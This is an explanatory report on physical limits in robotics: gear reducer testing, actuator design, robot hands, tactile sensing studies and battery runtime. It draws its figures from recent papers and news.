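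Simulation could shorten that round. Engineers could fit a model to wear data from reducers that have spent ten years in factory robots, then use it to predict the wear on a slightly different tooth shape. Measurements from the first few months of a new test would improve the prediction. The model is less trustworthy for a new alloy or lubricant, which might fail in a way that never appeared in the old data. Engineers would have to run some long tests before trusting the model for these materials, but the improved model could then serve many later designs.

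When the elasticity is below 1, a growing share of spending goes to the scarce input, which gives investors a reason to supply more of it. When they do, P rises in the formula, and so does the ceiling. Money can pay for testing many designs, but it doesn't remove the wait for slow wear. A company could build 1,000 test rigs and run 1,000 reducers for a year. If a hidden flaw broke 1% of reducers every year, about ten would fail, and the engineers would learn of the flaw. But if the teeth wore through in the eighth year, all 1,000 might pass.

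Engineers can also redesign the test. Running the joint day and night fits ten years of movement into three years and four months, and tripling its speed cuts that to about 13 months. But faster running can heat the lubricant and cause failures that wouldn't happen in normal use, or hide ones that would. Grease and seals also age when the joint stands still. Heat speeds up this ageing, but it can set off different chemical reactions, which is also a problem in battery ageing tests.

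The most effective redesign may be to drop the ten-year requirement. A robot maker could test a reducer for the equivalent of two years' use, sell it with a plan to replace it every two years, and keep the test rigs running so that they stay ahead of the robots in service. Wear sensors could identify reducers that need replacing sooner. During a fast takeoff, robots might become obsolete within a few years anyway, so a ten-year reducer would be of little use. Replacing reducers this often would require up to five times as many over a decade, plus the work of fitting them, and would move the bottleneck from the test rig to the reducer factory.

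## Actuators, gears and hands

A reducer that lasts ten years is of little use if another part of the joint fails first. A typical joint also contains an electric motor, a sensor that measures the joint's angle, and electronics that control the motor's current.

### How a joint works

Current in the motor's copper coils creates a magnetic field, which pulls on permanent magnets in the rotor, the part that spins. More current produces more torque, or turning force, which engineers measure in newton-metres (N m). Holding a one-kilogram bag at the end of a half-metre arm takes about 5 N m, not counting the weight of the arm.

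The reducer trades the motor's speed for torque:

joint torque = motor torque × N × efficiency

joint speed = motor speed ÷ N

Here N is the gear ratio, the number of turns the motor makes for each turn of the joint. Efficiency is the share of the motor's work that remains after friction. Suppose a motor produces 1 N m at 3,000 turns a minute. With a ratio of 10 and an efficiency of 90%, the joint gets 9 N m at 300 turns a minute. With a ratio of 100 and an efficiency of 70%, it gets 70 N m at 30 turns a minute, so a quarter turn takes half a second.

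An encoder measures the joint's angle, and the controller compares it with the target. Many robots use three control loops, one inside another. The outer loop converts a position error into a target speed, the middle loop converts a speed error into a target current, and the inner loop adjusts the voltage until that current flows. *AthenaZero* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that works this way and sends its motors new commands 1,000 times a second.

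To wipe a bench or close a lid, the robot has to control force as well as position. Motor torque rises with current, so the controller can estimate the torque at the joint from the motor current, but friction in the gears makes the estimate less accurate. A high gear ratio also makes the joint harder to push back. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (Sunbeam, 2025) explains that the rotor's resistance to changes in speed, as felt at the joint, increases with the square of the ratio. A ratio of 10 multiplies this resistance by 100 and a ratio of 100 multiplies it by 10,000, so an arm with a high gear ratio hits hard if it bumps into something.

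A motor with a low gear ratio produces more heat when holding a load. The heat in its coils rises with the square of the current, so holding the same weight with a ratio of 10 instead of 100 takes ten times the current and produces about a hundred times the heat. Too much heat can damage the wire insulation, degrade the lubricant and permanently weaken the magnets. *A Dual-Cam Parallel Elastic Actuator with Shared Gas-Spring Compensation for Humanoid Ankles* (2026) reduces the heat by using a gas spring to carry part of the load.

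Gear teeth need a small gap between them, which gives the joint some free play, called backlash. *COMPAct* (Singh, Kapa and colleagues, 2025) measured 0.59° of backlash in one planetary gearbox and 2.6° in another. At the end of a half-metre arm, that is about 5 mm and 23 mm, and 5 mm is enough to miss the mouth of a small vial. AthenaZero's gears allow at most 0.4 mm at the same distance. Pressing the teeth closer together reduces backlash but adds friction, as *RAIPAL* (2026) reports for a humanoid arm. Pressing them together also makes the gears wear out much faster, according to *Cable-Driven Actuation for Highly Dynamic Robotic Systems* (2018).

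### Types of reducer

In a planetary reducer, the motor turns a small central gear, which rolls several "planet" gears around the inside of a toothed ring. If the ring has 72 teeth and the central gear has 12, the reduction ratio is 1 + 72/12, or 7. A compound planetary reducer uses planets with two sets of teeth to reach higher ratios.

In a cycloidal reducer, an off-centre cam makes a lobed disc wobble around a ring of pins. The disc advances by one lobe for each turn of the motor, so 30 lobes give a ratio of 30.

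In a strain-wave reducer, also called a harmonic drive, an oval plug bends a thin toothed cup so that its teeth mesh with those of a rigid ring on two opposite sides. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the motor moves the cup by two teeth, which gives a reduction ratio of 100.

A roller screw converts rotation into a straight-line push. Threaded rollers between the screw and its nut spread the load over many points of contact. Some humanoids use roller screws in their legs, and miniature versions can move fingers.

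| Reducer | Typical ratio | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage planetary | 3 to 10 | Efficient, easy to push back | Needs a strong motor, has some backlash |
| Compound planetary | 20 to 50 | More torque from a small motor | More friction than a single stage |
| Cycloidal | 10 to over 100 | Thin, copes with heavy loads | Can stick and then jerk at low speed |
| Strain-wave | 50 to 160 | Almost no backlash | Less efficient, and the flexing cup can crack |
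| Roller screw | not comparable | Strong push in a straight line | Threads are hard to make precisely |

Many legged robots now use low-ratio drives, which combine a strong, flat motor with a single-stage planetary reducer. One reason, according to *Comparison between External and Internal Single Stage Planetary gearbox actuators* (2025), is that harmonic drives have so much friction that robots need a separate torque sensor at the joint, which adds cost and complexity.

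No reducer is best everywhere, even within one arm. The RAIPAL arm uses a gear ratio of 22 in the upper arm, where the joints carry the most weight, and 7.33 in the forearm, where speed matters more. *BiPathCPG* (2026) presents a compound planetary reducer with less backlash than cycloidal ones of similar ratio, but the cycloidal ones are thinner.

### Why hands are hardest

A hand needs more joints than an arm, in far less space. In *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, Pei (2026) reviews more than 40 designs and finds that the most advanced are converging on 20 to 22 independently driven joints. Such a hand typically contains 16 to 20 motors, each 6 to 8 mm across. Halving a motor's length and diameter cuts its volume to an eighth and its torque to an eighth or less. More gearing can make up for the lost torque, but then tiny gear teeth have to carry large forces.

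Designers can put the motors in the fingers and palm, as in Unitree's Dex5-S, which has 22 driven joints and weighs 620 g. This makes each joint easy to control but hard to cool. They can also put larger motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables called tendons. Tesla's Optimus V3 has 25 such motors per arm, according to patent analyses that Pei cites. Tendons keep the hand light, but they rub, stretch and go slack. A cheaper option is to have each motor move several joints through rigid links. Six motors can then drive a whole hand, though its fingers can't move as freely.

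Extra joints seem to help robot hands grip objects securely. The electronics company Xiaomi examined 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 driven joints achieved stable grasps 15% to 38% more often than those with 6 to 15. Xiaomi makes a 21-joint hand, so it had a commercial interest in this result. For many jobs, a simple gripper may be enough.

A hand can also form a grasp without being strong enough to hold on. One hand in Pei's review can make all 33 grasps on a standard list, but its fingertips press with only about 2 N on average, roughly the weight of a 220 g object. The hand in *Design and Validation of an Antagonistic Tendon-Driven Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) reaches about 29 N.

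Lifetime is a bigger problem. Makers rate leading hands for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, while a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 a day. At that rate, a hand would reach its rated life in one to two months. Pei warns against treating this as a replacement schedule, because the ratings don't share a standard load or definition of failure. Heavy loads can drastically shorten a hand's life. Pei cites installers who say some widely used models break after gripping a 5 kg object about 50 times.

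Academic tests are less demanding. The hand in *Aero Hand Open* (2026) opened and closed more than 400,000 times over 90 hours without breaking a cable. *ORCA* (2025) reports that its hand, with fans cooling the motors, grasped a soft object 2,250 times in two and a half hours without breaking down. These results are encouraging for cheap research hands, but neither test measured how long a hand lasts under a factory load.

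### Progress over the last decade

There is no trustworthy series for the torque density (torque per kilogram), price or lifetime of robot actuators over the past decade. Makers quote torque density using either rated torque, which an actuator can sustain, or peak torque, which it can produce only in short bursts. The DM8009, a commercial actuator common in legged robots, has a density of 22 N m per kilogram by rated torque and 45 by peak torque. Comparing one actuator's rated figure with a newer one's peak figure could therefore show a doubling when nothing had improved. Sunbeam adds that even a fair torque figure reveals little without the speed, the joint angle and how long the actuator can keep going. Companies often describe their joints as "human-level", but the term has no standard definition.

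Prices are also hard to compare, because the hands differ in strength, sensors and support, and some prices cover only parts. The LEAP research hand cost about $2,000 in parts in 2023, around an eighth of the price of the established Allegro Hand. By 2026 the parts for Aero Hand Open cost $314, two thirds of it for seven motors, and the Dex5-S sold for about $6,500. The Shadow Hand, a long-established research hand, still costs more than $100,000. Pei concludes that cost is falling fast, but notes that a chart of such prices can't establish a decline over time.

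One reason to expect cheaper hands is that Chinese micro-motors reportedly cost 30% to 40% as much as imported ones, though they still lag at the smallest sizes. For larger joints, *AGILOped* (2025) lists an off-the-shelf actuator with a rated torque of 18 N m at $545. Average selling prices for complete humanoids were as high as $200,000 in 2024, according to Stanford University.

### The robot half-marathons

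Races at least provide dated results over a fixed distance. In April 2025, six of 21 robots finished a half-marathon in Beijing, the fastest in 2 hours 40 minutes. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) reports that a year later a robot called Lightning, made by the phone company Honor, won in 50 minutes 26 seconds. Lightning was more than three times as fast as the best robot in 2025 and nearly seven minutes faster than the human record.

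Some of the improvement came from hardware. Lightning has 95 cm legs, joints with a peak torque of 400 N m, and a liquid cooling system that circulates more than four litres a minute. Yan Bin, Honor's chief robot architect, says in China Youth Daily's *这个“机器人迷”长大后，主导研发了两款人形机器人* (2026) that joints easily exceed 100 °C during sustained fast running, which limits speed and running time. Yan's team chose liquid cooling after repeated discussions and experiments.

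Software improved too. According to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), operators had to guide robots throughout the 2025 race, whereas Lightning navigated by itself. Autonomous navigation doesn't explain the speed, because a second, remote-controlled Lightning finished two minutes earlier. Better software for balance and gait probably contributed, but nobody has run the 2025 robots with the 2026 software, so we can't say how much.

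Software can also work around a hardware limit. In a 400-metre race in August 2026, the robot Tien Kung Omni ran with its hands in front of its face. Its developers had planned a human arm swing, but fast swinging overheats the shoulder joints, and training in simulation produced this gait, which avoids the overheating. The winning time in the main 400-metre event fell from 88 seconds to 38 in a year, according to Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026).

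In Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026), the roboticist Alan Fern attributes the half-marathon result mainly to Chinese hardware manufacturing, not to a scientific advance. That seems right for the motors and cooling. The race is weak evidence about reliability. The robot, Lightning, hit a barrier near the end and needed help to get up, and 50 minutes of running is very little compared with years of factory work.

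### Joints and bodies that software designed

Engineers designed Lightning, but several groups have recently used software for part of the design work. Most use programs that try thousands of designs in simulation.

*Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* (Huang, Dong and Zhao, 2026) optimises a motor together with its gearbox. *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (Boekel, Ding and Della Santina, 2026) does the same for the legs of a robot dog. MIT's *Using generative AI to help robots jump higher and land safely* describes how a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators, reshaped parts of a small jumping robot. In *The CREATOR Project* (2026), a program rearranged the iron, air and magnets inside a rotor without adding magnet material.

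| Study | Design | Baseline | Gain | Built and tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Motor and gearbox | DM8009 commercial actuator | About 60% more rated torque per kilogram | Yes |
| Boekel and colleagues | Leg lengths and knee springs | Same robot, average leg lengths, springs off | 19% less energy per metre on inspection, 36% less with a load | Yes |
| MIT | Links of a jumping robot | Similar human design | Jumps 41% higher | Yes |
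| *The CREATOR Project* | Motor rotor | Conventional rotor | 15% more torque | Simulation only |

Because simulating every candidate motor in detail would have taken too long, Huang and colleagues simulated 1,000 motors for each of seven basic layouts and fitted a formula that was quick to compute to the results. They then used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best designs so far, to search for actuators with high torque density that would make a simulated leg jump high. They built one of these actuators, which weighed 18.6% less than the DM8009 and made a test leg jump 18% higher at rated torque and 12% higher at twice rated torque.

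Those percentages come from comparisons in which the new actuator received more torque, because it has a higher torque rating. At nearly equal torque, 39 N m against 40 N m, the leg rose about 75 cm with either actuator. The new actuator's advantage is therefore that it can deliver more torque while weighing less. Much of that advantage comes from a gear ratio of 33 instead of 9, which allows a weaker motor but makes the joint harder to move by pushing on the leg. The rating comes from a simulation at a standard current, and short jumps don't show whether the actuator could sustain that torque without overheating.

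Boekel and colleagues first trained a controller that could walk with any leg design in the allowed range. Training took between 15 minutes and two hours on a desktop computer. A second program then chose the leg lengths and spring settings for each task. The baseline's springs were switched off, which makes the result look somewhat better. In simulation, an older method based on a rhythm generator and an evolutionary algorithm used 4% less energy on the inspection task. The gain there came from optimising body and movement together and didn't depend on the newest AI.

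Language models can also propose whole robots. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, designed robots to cross obstacles. On the easiest ramp, gap and bridge, all 12 designs worked in the real world, though one failed at first. On the hardest versions, seven designs reached real-world testing and only two worked. *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026) had language models design soft robots, but evaluated them in simulation. For soft hands, Pei describes a genetic algorithm that assessed nearly 400 designs, followed by physical tests on more than 900 tasks under human control.

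Building a part doesn't always confirm that it improves on the original. *Driving-Cycle-Aware Shape and Topology Optimization of an Interior Permanent Magnet Synchronous Machine* (2026) reports on two optimised rotors for vehicle motors. The measurements agreed with the simulations, but the paper compares the optimised rotors with the original only in simulation.

These studies are good evidence that software can find better designs using ordinary materials, but weaker evidence of a continuing acceleration, because each reports a single improvement over a chosen baseline. Running the same optimiser again on the same problem would gain much less. Further progress would need new materials, new mechanisms or better models of how parts fail.

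### Which limits are physical

Magnets and heat set the firmest limits. A motor's torque depends on its magnetic field and its current. The strength of the magnets and the amount of magnetism the surrounding iron can carry both limit the field. Once the field is at its limit, more torque requires more current or a bigger motor. Doubling the current produces four times the heat, so a cooling system that removes four times as much heat allows at most twice the sustained torque.

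Engineering determines how close a joint comes to these limits. Liquid cooling, springs that carry static loads, and a gear ratio that suits the task all get more out of the same magnets and copper. AI has the most room to help here, because software can search many combinations with little effort. But the trade-offs remain. For example, a program can find the best compromise between backlash and friction for a given joint, but it can't remove both by choosing a different ratio.

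Manufacturing determines whether the finished part matches the design. Huang and colleagues' motor produced 6.8% less torque per unit of current than their model predicted, and the finished actuator was 5.8% heavier. Together with other losses, these differences made the leg rise 17% less than predicted. Manufacturing is also the main obstacle to cheap micro-motors and precise gears, and the supply of reducers limits how many robots companies can build. AI could improve machining and inspection, but factories would still have to install the equipment and their workers would have to learn to run it.

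Durability involves all three kinds of limit, and designers often leave it until last. *BiPathCPG* and *ORCA* both leave endurance tests or tests to failure for future work. Building can also lag behind design. Huang and colleagues built their prototype from a design produced by an earlier version of their optimiser, and had not yet built one from the improved version.

For now, a hand's rated life is short enough to test quickly. At the speed of the Aero Hand test, 300,000 cycles take about three days. A hand that made 10,000 grasps a day for ten years would need to survive 36.5 million cycles, which would take almost a year to test at the same speed. As hands become more durable, testing the next improvement will take longer unless engineers find a reliable way to speed up wear.

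## Sensors and the sense of touch

Besides motors and gears, a robot hand needs sensors that measure where its fingers are and what they are touching. Some are cheap and common, while others are expensive, fragile or hard to use well.

### What robots measure

Some sensors, such as joint encoders, measure the robot's own state. Inertial units measure acceleration and rotation, which a legged robot needs to keep its balance. Force-torque sensors, usually at the wrist, measure how hard the robot is pushing or twisting, often from the slight bending of a piece of metal. Other sensors measure the world. They include cameras, depth sensors that measure the distance to each point in view, and tactile sensors that measure aspects of contact such as pressure, slip or texture.

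Cameras and inertial units are cheap because phone makers buy them in huge numbers, and many motors come with an encoder. But the Stanford Emerging Technology Review lists force sensors, along with actuators and hands, among the high-value parts that keep humanoids expensive. A basic tactile sensor costs only a few dollars, but it has to survive constant contact, and robots have little recorded touch data to learn from.

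### How tactile sensors work

Most tactile sensors measure how a soft material deforms under pressure.

- A resistive sensor contains a material whose electrical resistance changes when something presses on it. It is simple and cheap, but usually misses shear, the sideways force that can warn of slipping.
- A capacitive sensor has two conducting layers with a soft insulator between them. Pressing the layers closer together lets them hold more charge at the same voltage. Electrical interference can disturb the reading.
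- A magnetic sensor has small magnets inside a soft pad. Chips underneath measure how the magnetic field changes as the pad deforms, which reveals shear as well as pressure.
- A camera-based sensor films a soft gel skin from the inside. Lighting shows the shape of each dent, and dots in the gel move sideways when an object drags on it.

A contact microphone instead picks up the vibrations of impacts and slips. *TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared six tactile sensors, none of them capacitive. The table shows five of the six. Response time is how long the sensor took to reach 90% of its highest reading.

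| Sensor | Type | Measuring points | Readings per second | Response time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSR | Resistive, single pad | 1 | On demand | 0.02 s | $5 |
| FlexiTac | Resistive grid | 384 | 20 to 100 | 0.17 s | $35 |
| eFlesh | Magnetic | 5 | 100 | 0.03 s | $35 |
| Daimon | Camera-based | 76,800 | 60 or 120 | 0.13 s | $965 |
| Contact microphone | Vibration | 1 | 44,100 | 0.04 s | $27 |

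The expensive sensor didn't make the robot more successful. In one task, the robot had to rotate a container on a table without lifting it or letting it slide off. It succeeded in eight of ten attempts with the $5 pad, eight with the magnetic sensor and seven with the $965 camera-based sensor. Ten attempts are too few to rank the sensors, and the camera-based one might do better on a task that depends on fine detail.

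Durability is a more serious weakness. Camera-based sensors can be compressed by 1 to 8 mm before they are damaged, depending on the design, according to *DigiTac* (2022). Readings can also drift. Zorin and colleagues pressed most of their sensors 60 times in an hour, during which the resistive grid's resting signal wandered and the magnetic sensor drifted steadily. A busy robot hand in a warehouse would make 60 grasps in about ten minutes.

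### Comparison with a fingertip

Camera-based touch sensors already detect finer detail than people can. *Minsight* (2023) describes a fingertip-sized one that resolves 0.6 mm, compared with 0.92 mm for human touch. Another can pick up the texture of a 3D-printed surface that a person wouldn't feel by resting a finger on it. According to *The Next Evolution of Artificial Sense of Touch* (2023), an artificial fingertip can produce 2,125 kilobytes of data a second, 85 times as much as a human one. The gel in these sensors partly limits the detail. *TacEva* (2025) found that thin, stiff gels keep a dent sharp, while softer ones blur it.

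Human fingertips sense fast vibrations better than camera-based touch sensors do. *High-Bandwidth Biomimetic Finger for Tactile-Transparent Remote Texture Sensing* (2026) explains that people rely mainly on vibrations to distinguish real textures from artificial ones, and that fingertip tissue naturally vibrates 100 to 260 times a second. A camera that takes 120 pictures a second can reliably record only vibrations slower than 60 a second. A contact microphone covers the whole range but doesn't show where on the finger the contact is.

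People also have about 17,000 touch receptors across the whole hand, including an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 at each fingertip. Robots often have one small sensing pad per finger.

### Brooks's argument

In September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoid companies were collecting the wrong data. Brooks's companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots. His latest company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment.

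People depend heavily on touch to handle objects. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

According to Brooks, machine learning succeeded at speech recognition, image labelling and language only after engineers had found good ways to represent the data, even though the systems seem to learn everything from raw data. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands using methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep compressed speech intelligible. No comparable technology exists for recording, storing and playing back touch. Yet Figure and Tesla were planning to train their humanoids on videos of people at work, which contain no touch data. Brooks concludes that these robots won't become dexterous,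 and that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of skill. Current methods mostly map the latest sensor readings to the robot's next action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

In Cotra and Lee's conversation, the interviewer, Clara Collier, describes a common reply. Cameras can't do everything a human eye does, but self-driving cars make up for this with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A robot hand could likewise combine a simple pressure sensor with infrared or other sensors that people don't have.

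According to the reply, robots need information about contact but don't have to get it the way people do. The match video is consistent with this, because the woman did light the match with numb fingertips, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand. The video is strong evidence that fingertip touch makes people faster, but weaker evidence that the task is impossible without it.

### The same task with and without touch

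Several groups have tested the value of touch directly by training a robot on the same demonstrations with and without the tactile signal.

Funk, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Tactile Sensing for Imitation Learning*, trained a robot to light matches. The match was already in its gripper, so the robot didn't have to pick it up, the step that gave the woman in the video the most trouble. After 20 demonstrations, the robot succeeded 80% of the time with a camera and touch, but at most 20% with the camera alone. Without touch, it often missed the striking surface or pressed too lightly or too hard. With touch alone, it tended to put the match in the wrong place.

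Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, ran 1,000 trials on six kinds of task. For three of these, they also tested the robot with and without a wrist camera, while other cameras still showed the scene. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Physical Tactile Cues Matter for Contact-Rich Imitation Learning?*, put a camera-based touch sensor on one finger of a gripper and tested three tasks, including turning a test tube and inserting it into a holder. Across the three tasks, touch raised the success rate from 58% to 79%.

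*ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest counter-evidence. It compared two vision-only methods with published versions of them that add touch, on four tasks with 30 trials each. The stronger vision-only method succeeded in 67 of 120 trials, and its touch version in 50. The weaker one succeeded in 40 trials without touch and 33 with it.

| Study | Task | Trials per condition | Without touch | With touch |
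|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funk and colleagues | Lighting a match | 30 | 20% | 80% |
| Yang, Tangri and colleagues | Taking a marker from an opaque bag, no wrist camera | 60 | 22% | 82% |
| Yang, Tangri and colleagues | The same, with a wrist camera | 60 | 50% | 72% |
| Yang, Tangri and colleagues | Placing a rigid block, with a wrist camera | 25 | 60% | 60% |
| Qin and colleagues | Turning and inserting a test tube | 30 | 47% | 77% |
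| Zorin and colleagues | Inserting a plug, magnetic sensor | 10 | 30% | 70% |
| Xiang and colleagues | Threading a nut, stronger method | 30 | 47% | 47% |
| Xiang and colleagues | Tightening a screw with an Allen key, stronger method | 30 | 57% | 10% |

Touch helps most when the robot can't see the contact, and it makes little difference to placing a block in plain view. It can also distinguish objects that look identical. Zorin and colleagues tested this with two matching cans, one empty and one full of marbles. Without touch, the robot tended to set its gripper to the same average width for both, but with touch it learned a different width for each.

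Touch sometimes misled the robot in the Allen key task. The key often slips a little in the gripper during normal work, and the robot tended to treat a slip as a sign that the screw was tight, so it stopped too early. In other tasks the back of the finger hit the object, and the sensor missed the contact because it covered only the inner fingertip. The robots also didn't learn to feel around for the holes of a socket, although the people demonstrating the task had done this. These failures suggest that a better sensor alone wouldn't be enough, which bears on the wider dispute over whether robots' bodies or their control hold them back.

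This comparison is less controlled than the others because the touch methods differed from the vision-only methods in more than the touch signal. It therefore tests how well two particular methods use touch. One of them had an advantage when a door needed a 72° turn of the knob instead of the 60° in training. It still succeeded in 80% of trials, while the success rates of the other three methods fell by about half. But when the knob was 5 mm narrower, all four methods failed every time.

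That last result supports Brooks's complaint that robot skills don't generalise, and adding touch didn't solve the problem. The other experiments support the premise that touch matters but weaken the idea that robots must first match the human hand. Cheap, crude sensors produced large gains after a few dozen to about 200 demonstrations per task. *SimpleTouch* (2026) averaged 77.5% on six tasks with 50 demonstrations each, without first training its controller on a large collection of touch data. But all these robots learned one narrow task at a time, and most had simple grippers, so they are far from the general dexterity Brooks has in mind.

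### Getting more from the same sensor

Software can provide part of the benefit of touch. In the match experiment, Funk and colleagues trained one version of the robot with the touch signal switched off at random half the time. Using only the camera, it then succeeded in 40% of trials, twice as often as a robot trained without touch data. With 70 demonstrations, the camera-only robot did nearly as well as the robot with touch had done with 20, although it still struggled when the striking paper changed.

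In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a "teacher" model that used cameras and touch, then trained a camera-only "student" to copy the teacher's actions and some of its internal calculations. On four real tasks, with 20 trials each, a model trained without touch succeeded 50% of the time, the student 72.5% and the teacher 76.25%. Halving the brightness of the camera images lowered the student's success rate by six points and the teacher's by less than three, so live touch still made the robot somewhat more robust.

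Another approach is to have a model predict the touch signal from the camera image. *Imagining the Sense of Touch* (2026) reports that this recovers a substantial part of the benefit of real sensors. In tests by Yang, Wang and colleagues, however, the same method reached only 55%, barely better than having no touch. They suggest that errors in the predicted touch carry over into the robot's movements. In *FELT* (2026), a robot trained with touch inserted a tube in 55% of trials, but in only 20% when its tactile input was replaced with zeros. A robot trained without touch succeeded in 40%. A robot whose touch sensor breaks at work could therefore perform worse than one trained without touch.

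AI can also generate practice data. In *ViTacWorld* (2026), artificial practice runs with matching touch signals raised a robot's success rate from 43% to 79.5%. A version without touch improved by 34.5 points, compared with 36.5 with touch, so most of the gain came from the extra practice.

Qin and colleagues improved how the tactile sensor's output was interpreted, without changing the sensor's gel or camera. A neural network converted the colours in the gel image into a map of the dent's shape, and other software tracked the dots to measure shear. The robot's success rate over the three tasks was 73% when it received the raw image. This rose to 79% when the image, shape and shear were handled separately, and to 86% with a better way of combining touch with the wrist camera.

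This kind of progress can skip most of the feedback loop. If AI designed a tougher gel, someone would have to make it, test how it wears and fit it to every robot hand. A better way to read the existing gel would also need physical trials, but a company could then send it to all its robots in a day. The camera-only student doesn't need a tactile sensor on the working robot, though someone has to collect touch data for the teacher. Brooks could therefore be right that robots need touch data for training but wrong that they need tactile sensors at work.

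Software can only recover information that the sensor has recorded in some form. A photograph of the two cans doesn't show which one holds the marbles, so no amount of training would let a model tell from the photograph.

### When the instrument is the slow step

Sensors can also limit progress in a laboratory, either by failing to detect something, as the X-ray measurements did in the Tokyo thin-film experiment, or by taking too long. Many instruments measure a weak signal and have to collect it for some time before it stands out from random noise.

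An X-ray scan of a powder works by counting X-rays one at a time. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so 100 counts have an error of about 10%, and 10,000 counts have an error of about 1%. If a ten-minute scan collects 100 counts from a faint feature that would reveal an impurity, reducing the error to 1% would take 100 times as long, or nearly 17 hours per sample.

Whether the scan time slows the laboratory down depends on the other steps. The Berkeley group's two furnaces, when full, could finish one sample every hour and three quarters on average. A ten-minute scan would keep up with them, but a 17-hour scan would make the X-ray instrument the bottleneck. Faster robot arms would then only lengthen the queue for it.

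The laboratory could buy more instruments, or one with a brighter X-ray source. Collecting X-rays ten times as fast would cut the scan to an hour and 40 minutes, just enough to keep pace with the furnaces. Software might save as much time on the old instrument. If only two crystal structures were still plausible, and their X-ray patterns differed at only a tenth of the angles, the instrument could measure just those angles. It could also stop as soon as the answer was clear. A shorter scan could miss an unexpected impurity, so the laboratory would still need some full scans.

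## Batteries

A robot that runs on a battery sooner or later has to stop for more energy.

### What limits working time

The time a robot can work on one charge is

runtime = usable stored energy ÷ average power

with energy in watt-hours (Wh) and power in watts (W). According to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*, the Figure 03 humanoid has a 2.3 kWh (2,300 Wh) battery and runs for five hours "at peak performance". Figure doesn't give the average power, but dividing 2,300 Wh by five hours implies 460 W. That is plausible, because a 2022 prototype of Tesla's Optimus, also with 2.3 kWh, used about 100 W sitting down and 500 W walking briskly, according to Teslarati.

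Figure 03 would run for six hours instead of five if its battery stored 20% more energy at the same weight, and for ten hours if it stored twice as much. Figure could instead use a lighter battery and keep the five-hour runtime, but the benefit would be smaller. Good cells store about 265 Wh per kilogram, so the battery contains roughly 9 kg of them. Doubling the energy density would save a little over 4 kg, or about 7% of the weight of a 60 kg robot.

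Higher energy density helps a robot more if it has to keep energy in reserve. Agility Robotics' Digit can run for 90 minutes, but Futurism reports that only 30 of them are normally usable. The robot keeps the other hour in reserve so that an interruption doesn't leave it without power in the middle of a task. If the reserve stayed at an hour, 20% more energy would raise the usable time from 30 minutes to 48, and twice the energy would raise it to two hours.

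Using less power extends a robot's runtime just as well as storing more energy. *X2-N* (2026) describes a 30.7 kg robot that can switch between feet and wheels. Moving at one metre per second, it drew 173 W from its battery when walking and 111 W when rolling, so it could run 56% longer on wheels. No battery expected soon offers such a gain as cheaply. When rolling at 0.4 metres per second, the robot drew 94 W, but its joints and wheels produced only 11 W of mechanical power. Most of the rest went to the computer and electronics or turned into heat, and better chips and motor control could reduce this power use.

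In July 2026 the Chinese company UBTech said that full-size humanoid robots typically run for two to four hours (TechNode, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four*, 2026). In November it announced the Walker S3, a humanoid that it says can work for up to eight hours (TechNode, *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life*, 2026). UBTech did not give a battery capacity with this claim, so the longer runtime could come from a bigger battery, a more efficient robot or lighter work.

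### Working around the battery

McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* calls the battery the main obstacle to robots working a full shift of eight to 12 hours. But a robot doesn't need to finish a shift on one charge. Suppose it works until the battery is empty, recharges fully and starts again. Ignoring losses, and the fact that charging slows down as a battery fills up, the share of time it spends working is

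charging power ÷ (charging power + average power in use)

At the same charging power, a bigger battery doesn't change the share of time a robot can work, because it runs for longer but takes proportionally longer to fill. The Figure 03 robot charges at 2 kW and uses about 460 W, so it could work 81% of the time. With twice the energy density, it would take half as many charging breaks, each twice as long, and would still work 81% of the time unless it could also charge faster.

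Agility has chosen faster charging for its next robot, Digit 5. It should work for 90 minutes after nine minutes of charging, according to *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That is ten minutes of work per minute of charging, compared with two for Digit 4, and would raise the possible working time from 16 hours a day to nearly 22. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) gives a target consistent with this, of more than 20 hours. These are design targets, and customers' first trials are due in the first half of 2027.

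Swapping batteries is quicker still. Boston Dynamics (2026) says its Atlas humanoid runs for four hours, or two with heavy lifting, and can change its own batteries in three minutes. The used batteries then charge for an hour and a half while Atlas works. The table shows how much of the day each robot could work if it stopped only to charge or swap batteries.

| Robot | Work between breaks | Length of break | Share of time working |
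|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03, recharging | 5 hours | 1 hour 9 minutes | 81% |
| Digit 5, recharging (target) | 90 minutes | 9 minutes | 91% |
| Atlas with heavy lifting, swapping | 2 hours | 3 minutes | 98% |
| Atlas, swapping | 4 hours | 3 minutes | 99% |

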